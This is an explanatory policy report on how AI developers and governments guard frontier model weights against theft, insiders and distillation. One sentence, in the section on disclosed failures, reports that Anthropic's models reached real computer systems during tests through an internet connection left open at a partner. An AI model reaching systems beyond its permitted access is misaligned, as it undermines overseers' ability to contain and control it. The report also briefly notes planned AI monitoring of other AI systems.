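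## What AI developers have promised and done

No leading AI developer has publicly promised to meet RAND's SL5. The companies have published safety frameworks that describe the dangers they test their models for and the precautions they will take. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and note that most such efforts are voluntary. Under most frameworks, a company has to guard a model's weights more closely if tests suggest that the model has dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon.

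### The promises compared

Companies revise these frameworks often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Developer | Attackers it promises to stop | Attackers left out | What triggers stronger security | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Criminals, activists, corporate spies, most insiders, untargeted attacks by states | States that target Anthropic; insiders who can reach the weights | Ability to help novices make chemical or biological weapons | Company officers and board; outside reviewers in some cases |
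| OpenAI (April 2025) | Names none, but lists types of controls | Names none | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | Internal advisory group, board committee, outside security auditors |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Those that RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4 should stop | Top-priority state operations | SL2 for help with weapons or hacking, SL3 for speeding up AI research, SL4 for automating it | Internal councils |
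| Meta (February 2025) | Hackers and thieves in general | Names none | High or critical risk from hacking or from chemical and biological weapons | Senior managers |
| xAI (August 2025) | Motivated attackers who do not work for a state | States | None; one standard applies throughout | Designated staff |

Google DeepMind's security levels are the most specific, but it offers them as recommendations for the whole industry and argues that some precautions lose much of their value if competitors don't take them. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

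xAI said in August 2025 that it already met its standard. By its own account in court, an engineer had copied confidential files about Grok less than a month earlier. If that account is right, one employee had just done what the standard was supposed to prevent, although nobody has alleged that he took the model's weights.

Chinese developers have published less. Zhipu signed the commitments made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, which include investing to protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made broader pledges on testing, data security and infrastructure. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk management framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. None of the leading Chinese companies is known to have published a security standard that specifies which attackers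 the standard is meant to stop. Several release the weights of their best models, so they have more reason to guard their training methods than the weights.

### Anthropic's standard of May 2025

Anthropic has published the most about its security, which also makes it the easiest company to criticise. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes ASL-3, the standard under which the company released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic adopted the standard as a precaution. The company had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction, but it could no longer rule this out.

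The standard's most unusual measure was to limit the data leaving the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic called these limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until even an attacker who had thoroughly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. Setting the limits also had a side benefit, because engineers first had to work out what data normally left the company's systems.

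Anthropic also requires employees who need access to the weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Someone who steals one employee's account still has to deceive or recruit another employee.

These were among more than 100 new controls. Others blocked unapproved software on staff computers and required extra review of changes to sensitive code. About 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related jobs, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent range it had planned.

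#### The excluded attackers

The standard excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, along with about ten non-state groups with similar resources. It also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore covers a salesperson who tries to find the weights, but not the engineers best placed to take them, although the two-person rule still applies to those engineers.

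Anthropic widened this exclusion shortly before the standard took effect. Earlier versions of its policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which came into force on 14 May, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for states. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen if someone found a way around the safeguards than if one of a few employees stole the weights.

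That reasoning works for an employee who sells the weights to a single buyer, but not for one who posts them online. The LLaMA leak showed that one person can make a model available to anyone. The timing also looks bad, because Anthropic narrowed its promise just before having to keep it.

### What later revisions changed

In May 2025 Anthropic said it could leave out targeted state attacks because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not make such attackers much more dangerous. It added another reason in a February 2026 risk report, writing that stopping such attackers and sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

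The report also listed newer controls. Staff with powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Requests from outside approved networks fail even if they use valid credentials, so a stolen password is of little use on the thief's own computer.

Also in February, Anthropic rewrote its whole policy. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company had originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps this division:

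| Type of model | Anthropic's own plan for security | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Can help novices make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Can replace scarce experts in developing new ones | At least ASL-3, covering more uses | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
| Can automate AI research or greatly speed it up | Ambitious security research; central records of all critical development work, checked by AI | Roughly SL4, with protection even against insiders with the most access, including the chief executive |

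Anthropic argues that if one developer stops alone to improve its protections, less careful developers may take the lead. The company still commits to delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or if its competitors have strong protections and its own are weaker.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies and now works at Anthropic, defends the looser approach in *responsible scaling policy v3*. He writes that one original aim was to make companies hurry to prepare their protections, and that the embarrassment of missing a public target could do this even without ironclad commitments. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then judges for itself whether the argument is good.

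Mowshowitz has the better case on security against states. Under Anthropic's policy, a model reaches the third row of the table if, among other conditions, AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was that AI about doubled that pace. If that estimate is right, the company's own advice already called for something like SL4, but its policy did not require it to reach that level.

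### What the companies changed in practice

In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal security, and that DeepSeek's success that January had sped up the work. Staff on a sensitive project could discuss it only with others admitted to it, a practice called information tenting. OpenAI kept some technology on computers with no outside connection, used fingerprint scanners to control access to certain rooms, and blocked unapproved outgoing internet connections. That same month, ChatGPT agent became the first product OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in biology, which triggered the stronger controls in its framework. Much of what OpenAI has disclosed since concerns distillation.

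In April 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Claude Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to the weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

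Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records slower progress towards air gaps. In May 2026 the company postponed a study of isolated networks so that staff could work on ordinary security improvements, and said it doubted such networks would be feasible within one to two years. In October it reported that it had built a prototype, mainly to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had given less attention to the physical security that an isolated network also needs. It aims to finish most of the ordinary improvements by July 2027, although it thinks its models could automate AI research as early as the start of that year.

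Anthropic also built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. It is similar to the checks against a trusted copy described earlier, but it is mainly meant to detect tampering with the model. So far it has caught one harmless glitch.

### The delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he explains that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". (Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.) Anthropic delayed mainly to gain time to improve the model's alignment and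 the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

Some coverage confused the pretraining delay with other measures. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as a delay to a model's release. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that catch misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model. Only the pretraining delay was meant to protect weights, which nobody can steal before they exist.

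Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is 11.5 per cent of a year, slightly below the 12.5 per cent slowdown that the earlier illustration gave as the most a developer should accept to prevent a theft. The true loss is probably smaller, because the delay applies to one training run and not to all the company's research, and better security will also protect later models.

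Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says the announcement is a step in the right direction but doesn't go far enough. He wants a pause in AI research and development and an international agreement, mainly because he thinks making very capable AI safe will take many years. For security alone, a six-week delay could be useful if the company already knows what it needs to fix, but it is too short to construct a shielded building or design a chip. Amodei said he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, but Anthropic itself will decide whether it was.

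### How good is the security in practice?

Outsiders have little information about the leading companies' security because the auditors and hired hackers who test it usually report in confidence. Anthropic says that outside auditors suggested important improvements to the design of its ASL-3 controls, but does not say what they were. The *Financial Times* reported in 2026 that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. That fits Thiergart's 2025 estimate that most frontier laboratories were moving from SL2 to SL3, and Anthropic's statement that it could not stop such attackers.

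Public rankings of AI developers mostly measure what the companies say they do. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gave Anthropic a C+ in July 2025, OpenAI a C and DeepSeek an F. It relied largely on published documents and a survey of the companies, so a company can score well by writing a good policy, even if it doesn't follow it.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an article on the forum LessWrong, makes a more specific criticism. Anthropic promises to withstand corporate espionage, and the article points out that this must include espionage by Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which run Claude in their own data centres. People at those companies can physically reach the machines that hold the weights. The reply from Anthropic's side was that its protection covers partners' employees who can touch the machines but have no authorised access to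 the weights. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, but the 2025 attacks on confidential computing showed how much someone with access to a server can do. The criticism is therefore plausible, though it concerns a weakness in security and does not report a theft.

Mistakes that companies disclose are often better evidence than their policies. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters Anthropic had announced as part of ASL-3 did not run on a large number of contractors' conversations. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into real computer systems during tests through an internet connection left open at an outside partner. Neither failure exposed any weights, but in both cases a safeguard that existed on paper was not working, and Anthropic took a long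 time to notice the first failure.

Anthropic's policy now requires outside review of some risk reports. If a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and the public version omits important information, at least one outside organisation with no financial interest in the company must review a nearly complete copy and publish its opinion. Johnson reports that staff from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also work inside the company, with access to its models similar to an employee's. They can probably judge its reasoning about risk well, but finding out whether a state could steal the weights requires skilled attackers with permission to try.

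### Why a company might spend too little

Because much of the benefit of good security goes to others, a measure can be a bad investment for the company and a good one for the public. Suppose that a measure costs $100 million and cuts the chance of a theft by a state by ten percentage points. The theft would cost the company $500 million and everyone else $5 billion:

Benefit to the company: 0.1 × $500 million = $50 million

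Benefit to everyone: 0.1 × $5.5 billion = $550 million

The measure is worth more than five times its cost, but a company that considered only its own profits would not buy it. The amounts are invented, and the result depends on how much harm a stolen model would do to others. Customers can't correct this by choosing a safer supplier, because they can't see how well a company guards its weights. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so it has no financial reason to prepare for damage beyond that.

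The usual argument against government security requirements is that companies will protect their model weights anyway, because the weights are their main asset. This argument has some support. Anthropic gave up months of new features in 2026 to improve its defences, and OpenAI restricted its own researchers. Banks and government agencies that buy AI services also ask hard questions about security, and they could stop buying from a company after a public theft.

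Developers have a much stronger commercial motive to stop rivals and leakers, who cost them revenue, than to stop an intelligence service that uses the model in secret. The written promises follow the same pattern. Anthropic and xAI promise to stop corporate spies and criminals but leave out states. That is partly because states are much harder to stop, but commercial self-interest also gives a company little reason to close the gap.

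### Screening staff without treating them as suspects

Controls on insiders have drawbacks even when nobody is a spy. A researcher without access to restricted work may repeat a mistake that someone with access has already made. Secrecy also limits what other laboratories learn. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some strategically important papers for six months.

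Restricting access to information can also make danger harder to spot. Anthropic used to share its full risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Since July 2026, it has promised the full version to at least 200 employees, and the others get a version with a few passages removed. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of the material. Both reasons are sensible, but fewer people can now compare what the company tells the public with what it knows.

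In June 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Google and OpenAI were vetting staff and applicants more strictly because of fears about Chinese spying. Such screening is sensitive because many of the people it affects were born abroad. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, compared with 37 per cent in the United States.

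Efforts to stop espionage have already gone wrong at American universities. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that also prosecuted academics, often for failing to disclose links with China. Several of those cases collapsed, including one against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The department ended the programme in 2022, acknowledging that it had created a perception of bias. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that about 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers. People who answer such a survey may be more worried than those who don't, but a laboratory that drove away even a small share of these researchers could lose more than a spy would take, and its rivals in China would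 gladly hire them.

A company's tone can also contribute to a researcher's decision to leave. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, wrote that Anthropic's description of China as an adversarial nation accounted for about 40 per cent of his decision. Fear of seeming prejudiced can keep people from raising legitimate concerns. In his account of a dispute with OpenAI, his former employer, Aschenbrenner said its personnel department called his warnings about Chinese espionage racist.

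Birthplace is a poor guide to who will steal. If a laboratory employs 500 people born in China and one of them is a spy, a rule that treats them all as suspects is wrong in 499 cases. It also misses an American who might steal to pay gambling debts. Birthplace does matter in one way, because a government can threaten relatives who live under its control. But employees with such relatives are potential victims, and they are more likely to report a threat if their employer hasn't treated them as suspects.

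The fairest controls apply to everyone with the same access. A rule that two people must approve any use of the weights works without anyone knowing where either was born. It also protects employees, because nobody can be forced to hand over something they can't reach alone. Anthropic plans to have central records by January 2027 that will let AI look for worrying behaviour by staff and by other AI systems. This monitoring will be unfair, and will repeat the universities' mistake, if the system learns to flag calls to family in Shanghai more readily than large downloads at midnight.

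Vetting is still worthwhile for the few people with the most access. Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that in February 2026 the company considered a trial of continuous vetting, with defined criteria, for high-risk jobs, but the trial was not one of the two projects chosen in April. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make such a scheme easier to accept. They would also improve security, because a company that must explain why it distrusts someone is less likely to rely on a hunch.

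## What governments have done and are asked to do

Developers have little commercial reason to stop foreign intelligence services, so governments will have to do it if anyone does. So far the United States has relied mostly on criminal law and trade restrictions, which work better against employees and companies than against spies. Its security standards for AI data centres are still drafts.

### Criminal law

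The main American law against stealing trade secrets, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, defines two crimes. For ordinary theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended someone other than the owner to profit and knew or intended that the theft would harm the owner. For economic espionage, they must instead prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, its agent, or an organisation it substantially owns or controls. They need not show that the government asked for the secret or received it. Proving the thief's intent or knowledge can still be difficult, because someone who hopes to sell to the Chinese state can look much like any other entrepreneur. The espionage charges against Linwei Ding failed largely for that reason.

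Taiwan and South Korea have made such cases easier to prove, at least for their most important technologies:

| Crime | What prosecutors must prove about the secret's destination | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| US, theft of trade secrets | Someone other than the owner was meant to profit | Up to 10 years |
| US, economic espionage | The thief intended or knew that a foreign government or a body it controls would benefit | Up to 15 years |
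| Taiwan, theft of core technology for a foreign power | The thief acted for a foreign or Chinese body, or one it controls | 5 to 12 years |
| Taiwan, theft of core technology for use abroad | The thief meant someone to use it outside Taiwan | 3 to 10 years |
| South Korea, leak of national core technology | The thief knew that someone would use it abroad | At least 3 years |

Taiwan's list of core technologies includes making chips with 14-nanometre or more advanced processes. Until July 2025, South Korean prosecutors had to prove that a defendant meant the technology to be used abroad. They now need to prove only that the defendant knew it would be. South Korea also raised the maximum fine from 1.5 billion won, about what the lowest-paid of three CXMT engineers allegedly earned in China, to 6.5 billion won.

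Prosecutors can more easily prove where a thief meant to use a secret than which government he meant to help. But a law based on where the secret would be used is broad enough to also treat a theft meant to help a friendly country's supplier, such as Tokyo Electron, as a crime against national security. An American version aimed at China would make changing jobs riskier for Chinese engineers than for their colleagues.

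The Justice Department's China Initiative drew the same criticism. A 2021 investigation by *MIT Technology Review* found 77 cases, only 19 of which included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese descent. Matthew Olsen, the official who ended the programme, said he had seen no sign that prejudice had influenced any decision. Critics objected to the programme's design as well as its decisions. They argued that naming a programme after a country encourages prosecutors to look for suspects from that country, and that undisclosed Chinese grants are much easier to detect than espionage.

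The people who direct state espionage rarely face criminal punishment. The United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, and none has stood trial. Xu Yanjun, the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States, received a 20-year sentence in 2022 for trying to steal aircraft engine technology, but he returned to China in a prisoner exchange two years later.

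### Chip controls and blacklists

Export controls on chips limit how many copies of a stolen model a thief can run, though they don't prevent the theft. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Chinese companies have got around this partly by renting chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. It exempts many sales to American-owned companies.

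The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. If so, the rule could delay one Moonshot model by about as much time as a stolen model would save in the earlier illustration.

Chip controls also give companies that are short of chips more reason to copy models. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, calls distillation a loophole that lets China avoid the controls by copying American models instead of training its own. This is an overstatement because a distiller still has to train a student model.

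In January 2025 the Biden administration also issued a rule on exporting the weights of the largest unpublished models. The Trump administration dropped it in May, two days before most companies had to comply. The rule could have made companies guard weights better in data centres abroad, but thieves would have ignored its licence requirement.

#### The Entity List

American companies need a licence to export to any firm on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and the department usually denies it. In June 2026 a panel of several agencies approved adding DeepSeek, CXMT and more than a hundred other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. By mid-October the government had not listed any company over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning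 Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

Listing would probably hurt CXMT more than DeepSeek. A chipmaker constantly needs parts and service for its machines, and losing American suppliers stalled Fujian Jinhua in 2018. DeepSeek already can't legally buy the best American chips, and the list wouldn't stop it from using Claude through a proxy service under a false name.

The government can also impose financial sanctions for theft without going to court. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which Congress passed in 2022, covers foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from significant theft of trade secrets. In October, the State Department described Ding's start-up in almost the same words. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* suggests considering the law against distillers too, although it is unsettled whether a model's answers can be trade secrets.

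Congress's defence act for 2026 also bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer, except for research and some security work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The ban protects military data from DeepSeek but does not protect American models from theft.

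### The distillation bill

The most developed proposal on distillation is a House bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. It would give the State Department and other agencies 180 days to identify foreign companies that copy closed American models or sell false accounts to those who do. The State Department would publish a list of the copiers, and officials would vote on whether to add them to the Entity List. The bill would also let the president freeze their American assets.

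The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the amended bill 43 to 0 in April 2026. It had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, supports a law but thinks the bill defines copying too broadly because it relies heavily on companies' terms of service. The text as introduced supports this criticism, since it covers foreigners from any country who break a term against training another model on a model's answers, even if they used no false account. A student in Paris who trained a small model on ChatGPT's answers could be put on a public list of attackers. A company could also broaden the law by rewriting its own terms.

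The timetable in the original text is odd too. Officials would have to vote on Entity List additions within 210 days of the bill becoming law, but only for copying that took place after the assessment was complete:

210 − 180 = 30 days

If the agencies used their full 180 days, the vote would cover at most a month of new copying. The large campaigns of 2026 could still lead to sanctions, but they would not count towards that vote.

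Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends leaving sanctions to the president because the government can then bargain with the threat of them, whereas automatic sanctions could not be traded for a promise to stop. The threat is useful for bargaining only if the other side believes it, and the decision to hold off in June for the sake of relations with Beijing gives Chinese companies some reason to doubt it.

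Other bills would require less. In October 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed having the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, write voluntary guidance against distillation. Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) notes that NIST would first have to define distillation and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers of open models. According to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026), a Senate package from August includes a yearly report on China's AI capabilities that would also track the illicit acquisition of intellectual property.

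### Standards for data centres

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, mainly for military and intelligence work. The data centres were meant to resist attacks by the most capable states.

A year later NIST published a first draft of part of the answer, SP 800-239. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, divide a data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management, and describe the threats to them. Their main recommendations are to:

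- log customers' questions and the model's answers, and screen for distillation
- watch for unusual access to data and models
- check every request, even from inside the network
- use confidential computing and chips that verify software before it runs
- require a person's approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into service

These are sensible but general. The draft mentions that a high-security data centre can limit how fast data leaves but, unlike RAND, doesn't suggest a figure. It also doesn't divide attackers into classes, so a company could follow all of it without knowing which attackers it could keep out.

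The draft also leaves out the site's perimeter, buildings, power and cooling systems, supply chain and staff, which NIST plans to cover separately. Until it does, the gap is serious, because most of the attack routes that RAND considered feasible only for states involve buildings, equipment or people.

CAISI, the part of NIST that works on AI, is also preparing a framework for the whole standard. Bennett Tomlinson, who co-wrote the draft, presented it at a workshop in July 2026, according to the agenda (NIST, 2026). At the same workshop, RAND presented an SL3 standard and the SL5 Task Force presented its own draft. A standard for SL3 is more urgent than one for SL5, since most frontier laboratories were only reaching SL3 in 2025.

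IAPS recommends starting the standard with current best practice and adding protection against states later. It says governments could then write the standard into contracts and export licences, and companies could use it to show insurers and customers how secure they are.

The Foundation for American Innovation says existing security standards don't fit AI training clusters. Ordinary data centres concentrate on inspecting traffic that enters and leaves, but most of the traffic in a training cluster runs between the chips, too fast for the usual inspection equipment. The cluster also regularly saves checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model that let training resume after a fault. A checkpoint is as easy to steal as the final weights, and the standards barely cover how to protect it. The think tank proposes writing an "overlay", a supplement that adapts NIST's strictest general set of controls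 to AI. That should be quicker than writing a new standard, and auditors already know the underlying controls.

NIST's advice is voluntary, but it may become mandatory for companies that sell to the government. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that earlier NIST publications became conditions of federal contracts.

### Help from the state

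Intelligence agencies sometimes learn about an attack before the victim does. In its April memorandum on distillation, the White House promised to tell American developers which foreign groups were copying their models and how. The agencies published some of this information in a joint advisory in September.

Developers also need to warn one another, but competitors that share information risk breaking antitrust law. Just Security says uncertainty about the law has limited what they share about distillation, and proposes official guidance like the statement regulators issued on cybersecurity in 2014. A 2015 law already protects companies that share information about cyberattacks, but it is due to expire in December 2026. The House version of the next defence act would extend it to 2035, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense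 Authorization Act* (2026), which supports the extension.

Companies are less willing to share information with the government. IAPS wants developers to report break-ins and near misses, either under a 2022 law on critical infrastructure or as a condition of federal contracts. It also wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to appoint two managers who would fund work on secure AI hardware and supply chains.

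The NSA knows more than any developer about how states break into networks. The defence act for 2026 requires the agency's director to write guidance on protecting AI systems from theft or sabotage by states, according to Legis1. Guidance is the easiest help to give, and probably the least useful to a company that already employs former intelligence staff. Such a company would gain more from warnings about particular attacks and the NSA's opinion of the equipment it plans to buy.

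The government could also help with vetting without giving every engineer a security clearance. American nuclear plants, most of them private, must by law have the FBI check the fingerprints of anyone who will enter protected areas alone. Congress could allow similar checks on the few people who can access model weights. A criminal record check would rarely expose a spy, though, and if the government searched intelligence files, someone could lose a job over information they are not allowed to see or dispute.

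#### Testing by state hackers

Only an attack by people with a state's skills can show whether a defence would stop a state. Security tests in banking offer a partial model. Since 2014 the Bank of England has had specialists attack major banks' live systems with methods copied from real hackers, and the European Union now requires large financial firms to undergo such tests at least every three years. The testers are usually private companies, so they lack a spy agency's secret tools.

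An agency's own hackers would give a harder test, but they have a reason to hold back. If they use a secret software flaw, the developer may notice it and have it fixed, and the agency could then no longer use it for spying. A developer that passed would therefore know only that it had withstood the methods the agency was willing to reveal.

### Faster power in exchange for security

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes that government offer AI developers access to electricity in return for better security. Developers badly want electricity because data centres wait years for a connection to the grid. Dominion, a utility with a large data-centre business, had requests for about 70 gigawatts in early 2026, nearly three times the highest demand it had ever served.

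IFP proposed giving data centres a faster grid connection if they both agreed to cut their power use when the grid was short of power and met binding security rules. A data centre would have to separate its control systems from its other networks, restrict remote access by suppliers, report attacks that could affect the grid, and have an outside organisation check all this before it opened. IFP made the proposal before a decision on grid connections that the federal energy regulator had promised for June 2026. IFP expected the grid industry's own standards to become enforceable no earlier than 2028.

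The proposal is meant to protect the grid. Hackers who controlled a large data centre could switch gigawatts of demand on and off in a fraction of a second, faster than power stations can respond. The rules cover only the systems that could cause such a disturbance, so a developer could meet every condition and still leave its model weights poorly guarded.

Governments could use the same bargain to protect model weights. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres on terms that included protecting model weights, but President Trump revoked the order that July. Because companies choose such a bargain, it needs less political support than a general requirement, but it covers only new data centres whose owners want to build quickly.

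### Security duties in law

The European Union has gone further than the United States. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can comply. Companies that sign it must state which attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. They also agree to encrypt the weights, limit who can access them, track every device that holds them, and have outsiders test the defences. If someone steals the weights, the company must send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of finding out.

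Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and xAI signed only the chapter that covers security. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the AI Act. The code does not require companies to withstand foreign intelligence services. It sensibly exempts a model from its security requirements if the model is less capable than one anybody can download.

The European Commission has been able to fine companies under these rules since August 2026. It would struggle to judge security at a data centre in Texas, but the duty to report a theft could matter a good deal, because companies could no longer choose to keep a breach quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023.

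California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights. They must report a theft of weights to the state only if it leads to death or injury, so they would not have to report one by a foreign intelligence service that quietly used the copied model for analysis.

### How far should the state go?

Voluntary standards don't change the incentives that lead companies to spend too little on security. People who want only voluntary standards argue that the technology changes too fast for regulation and that developers know their own systems best, and both points have some merit. Legislators in 2024 could well have required confidential computing without foreseeing that a $50 circuit board would defeat it in some cases.

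Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take over development of the most powerful AI and thinks only this can keep it from foreign spies. A government has security clearances, guarded sites and intelligence that a company lacks. But the US government also has a poor security record. In 2015 its Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen the records of 21.5 million people, including many who had applied for security clearances. Moving the laboratories would also be slow, and many of their foreign researchers might not be allowed to follow.

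Between these positions, the government could require a minimum level of security from any company that trains models above a certain capability. It would be reasonable to require SL3 soon, since most of the leading American companies claim to be near it already and the rule would mainly affect companies that are behind. Requiring SL5 would be premature, because nobody has yet built and tested a site that meets it. The government could instead pay for the first such site and test whether its own hackers can break in.

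#### Does secrecy make AI more dangerous?

Supporters of tighter security often say it gives developers more time to work on safety. George Whitesides, a sponsor of the October House bill, told Johnson that every month without theft is "a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs". That is true only if developers use the month to build safeguards. A lead over China doesn't let an American company slow down if its American competitors are close behind.

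Secrecy can also hide danger, because outside researchers can't test models that exist only inside closed government sites. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a secret American crash programme would alarm China, which might sabotage it instead of waiting to see who won. On this view, some spying is stabilising, because a government that can see its rival's progress is less likely to assume the worst.

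The argument supports letting outside inspectors see how a laboratory tests its models and the results, but it does little to justify leaving the weights unguarded. A rival can learn roughly how capable a model is without a copy, and a stolen copy could also reach people neither government wants to have it.

China also widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover any documents or data related to national security. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

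#### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China discussed AI at the highest level twice in the autumn of 2026. In September, Axios reported, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails. Neither side has announced an agreement on model theft. An incident channel could still help after a theft, for example if a stolen model without safeguards reached a criminal group that threatened both countries.

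In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither the American nor the Chinese government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. The security firm FireEye saw fewer Chinese break-ins around that time, but the decline had begun a year before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of continuing such hacking.

A similar promise would be even weaker for AI. The 2015 agreement covered theft for commercial advantage but not spying for national security, a distinction that has long suited American agencies too. A government that steals a frontier model can truthfully say it wants the model for security, even if its companies later learn from it.
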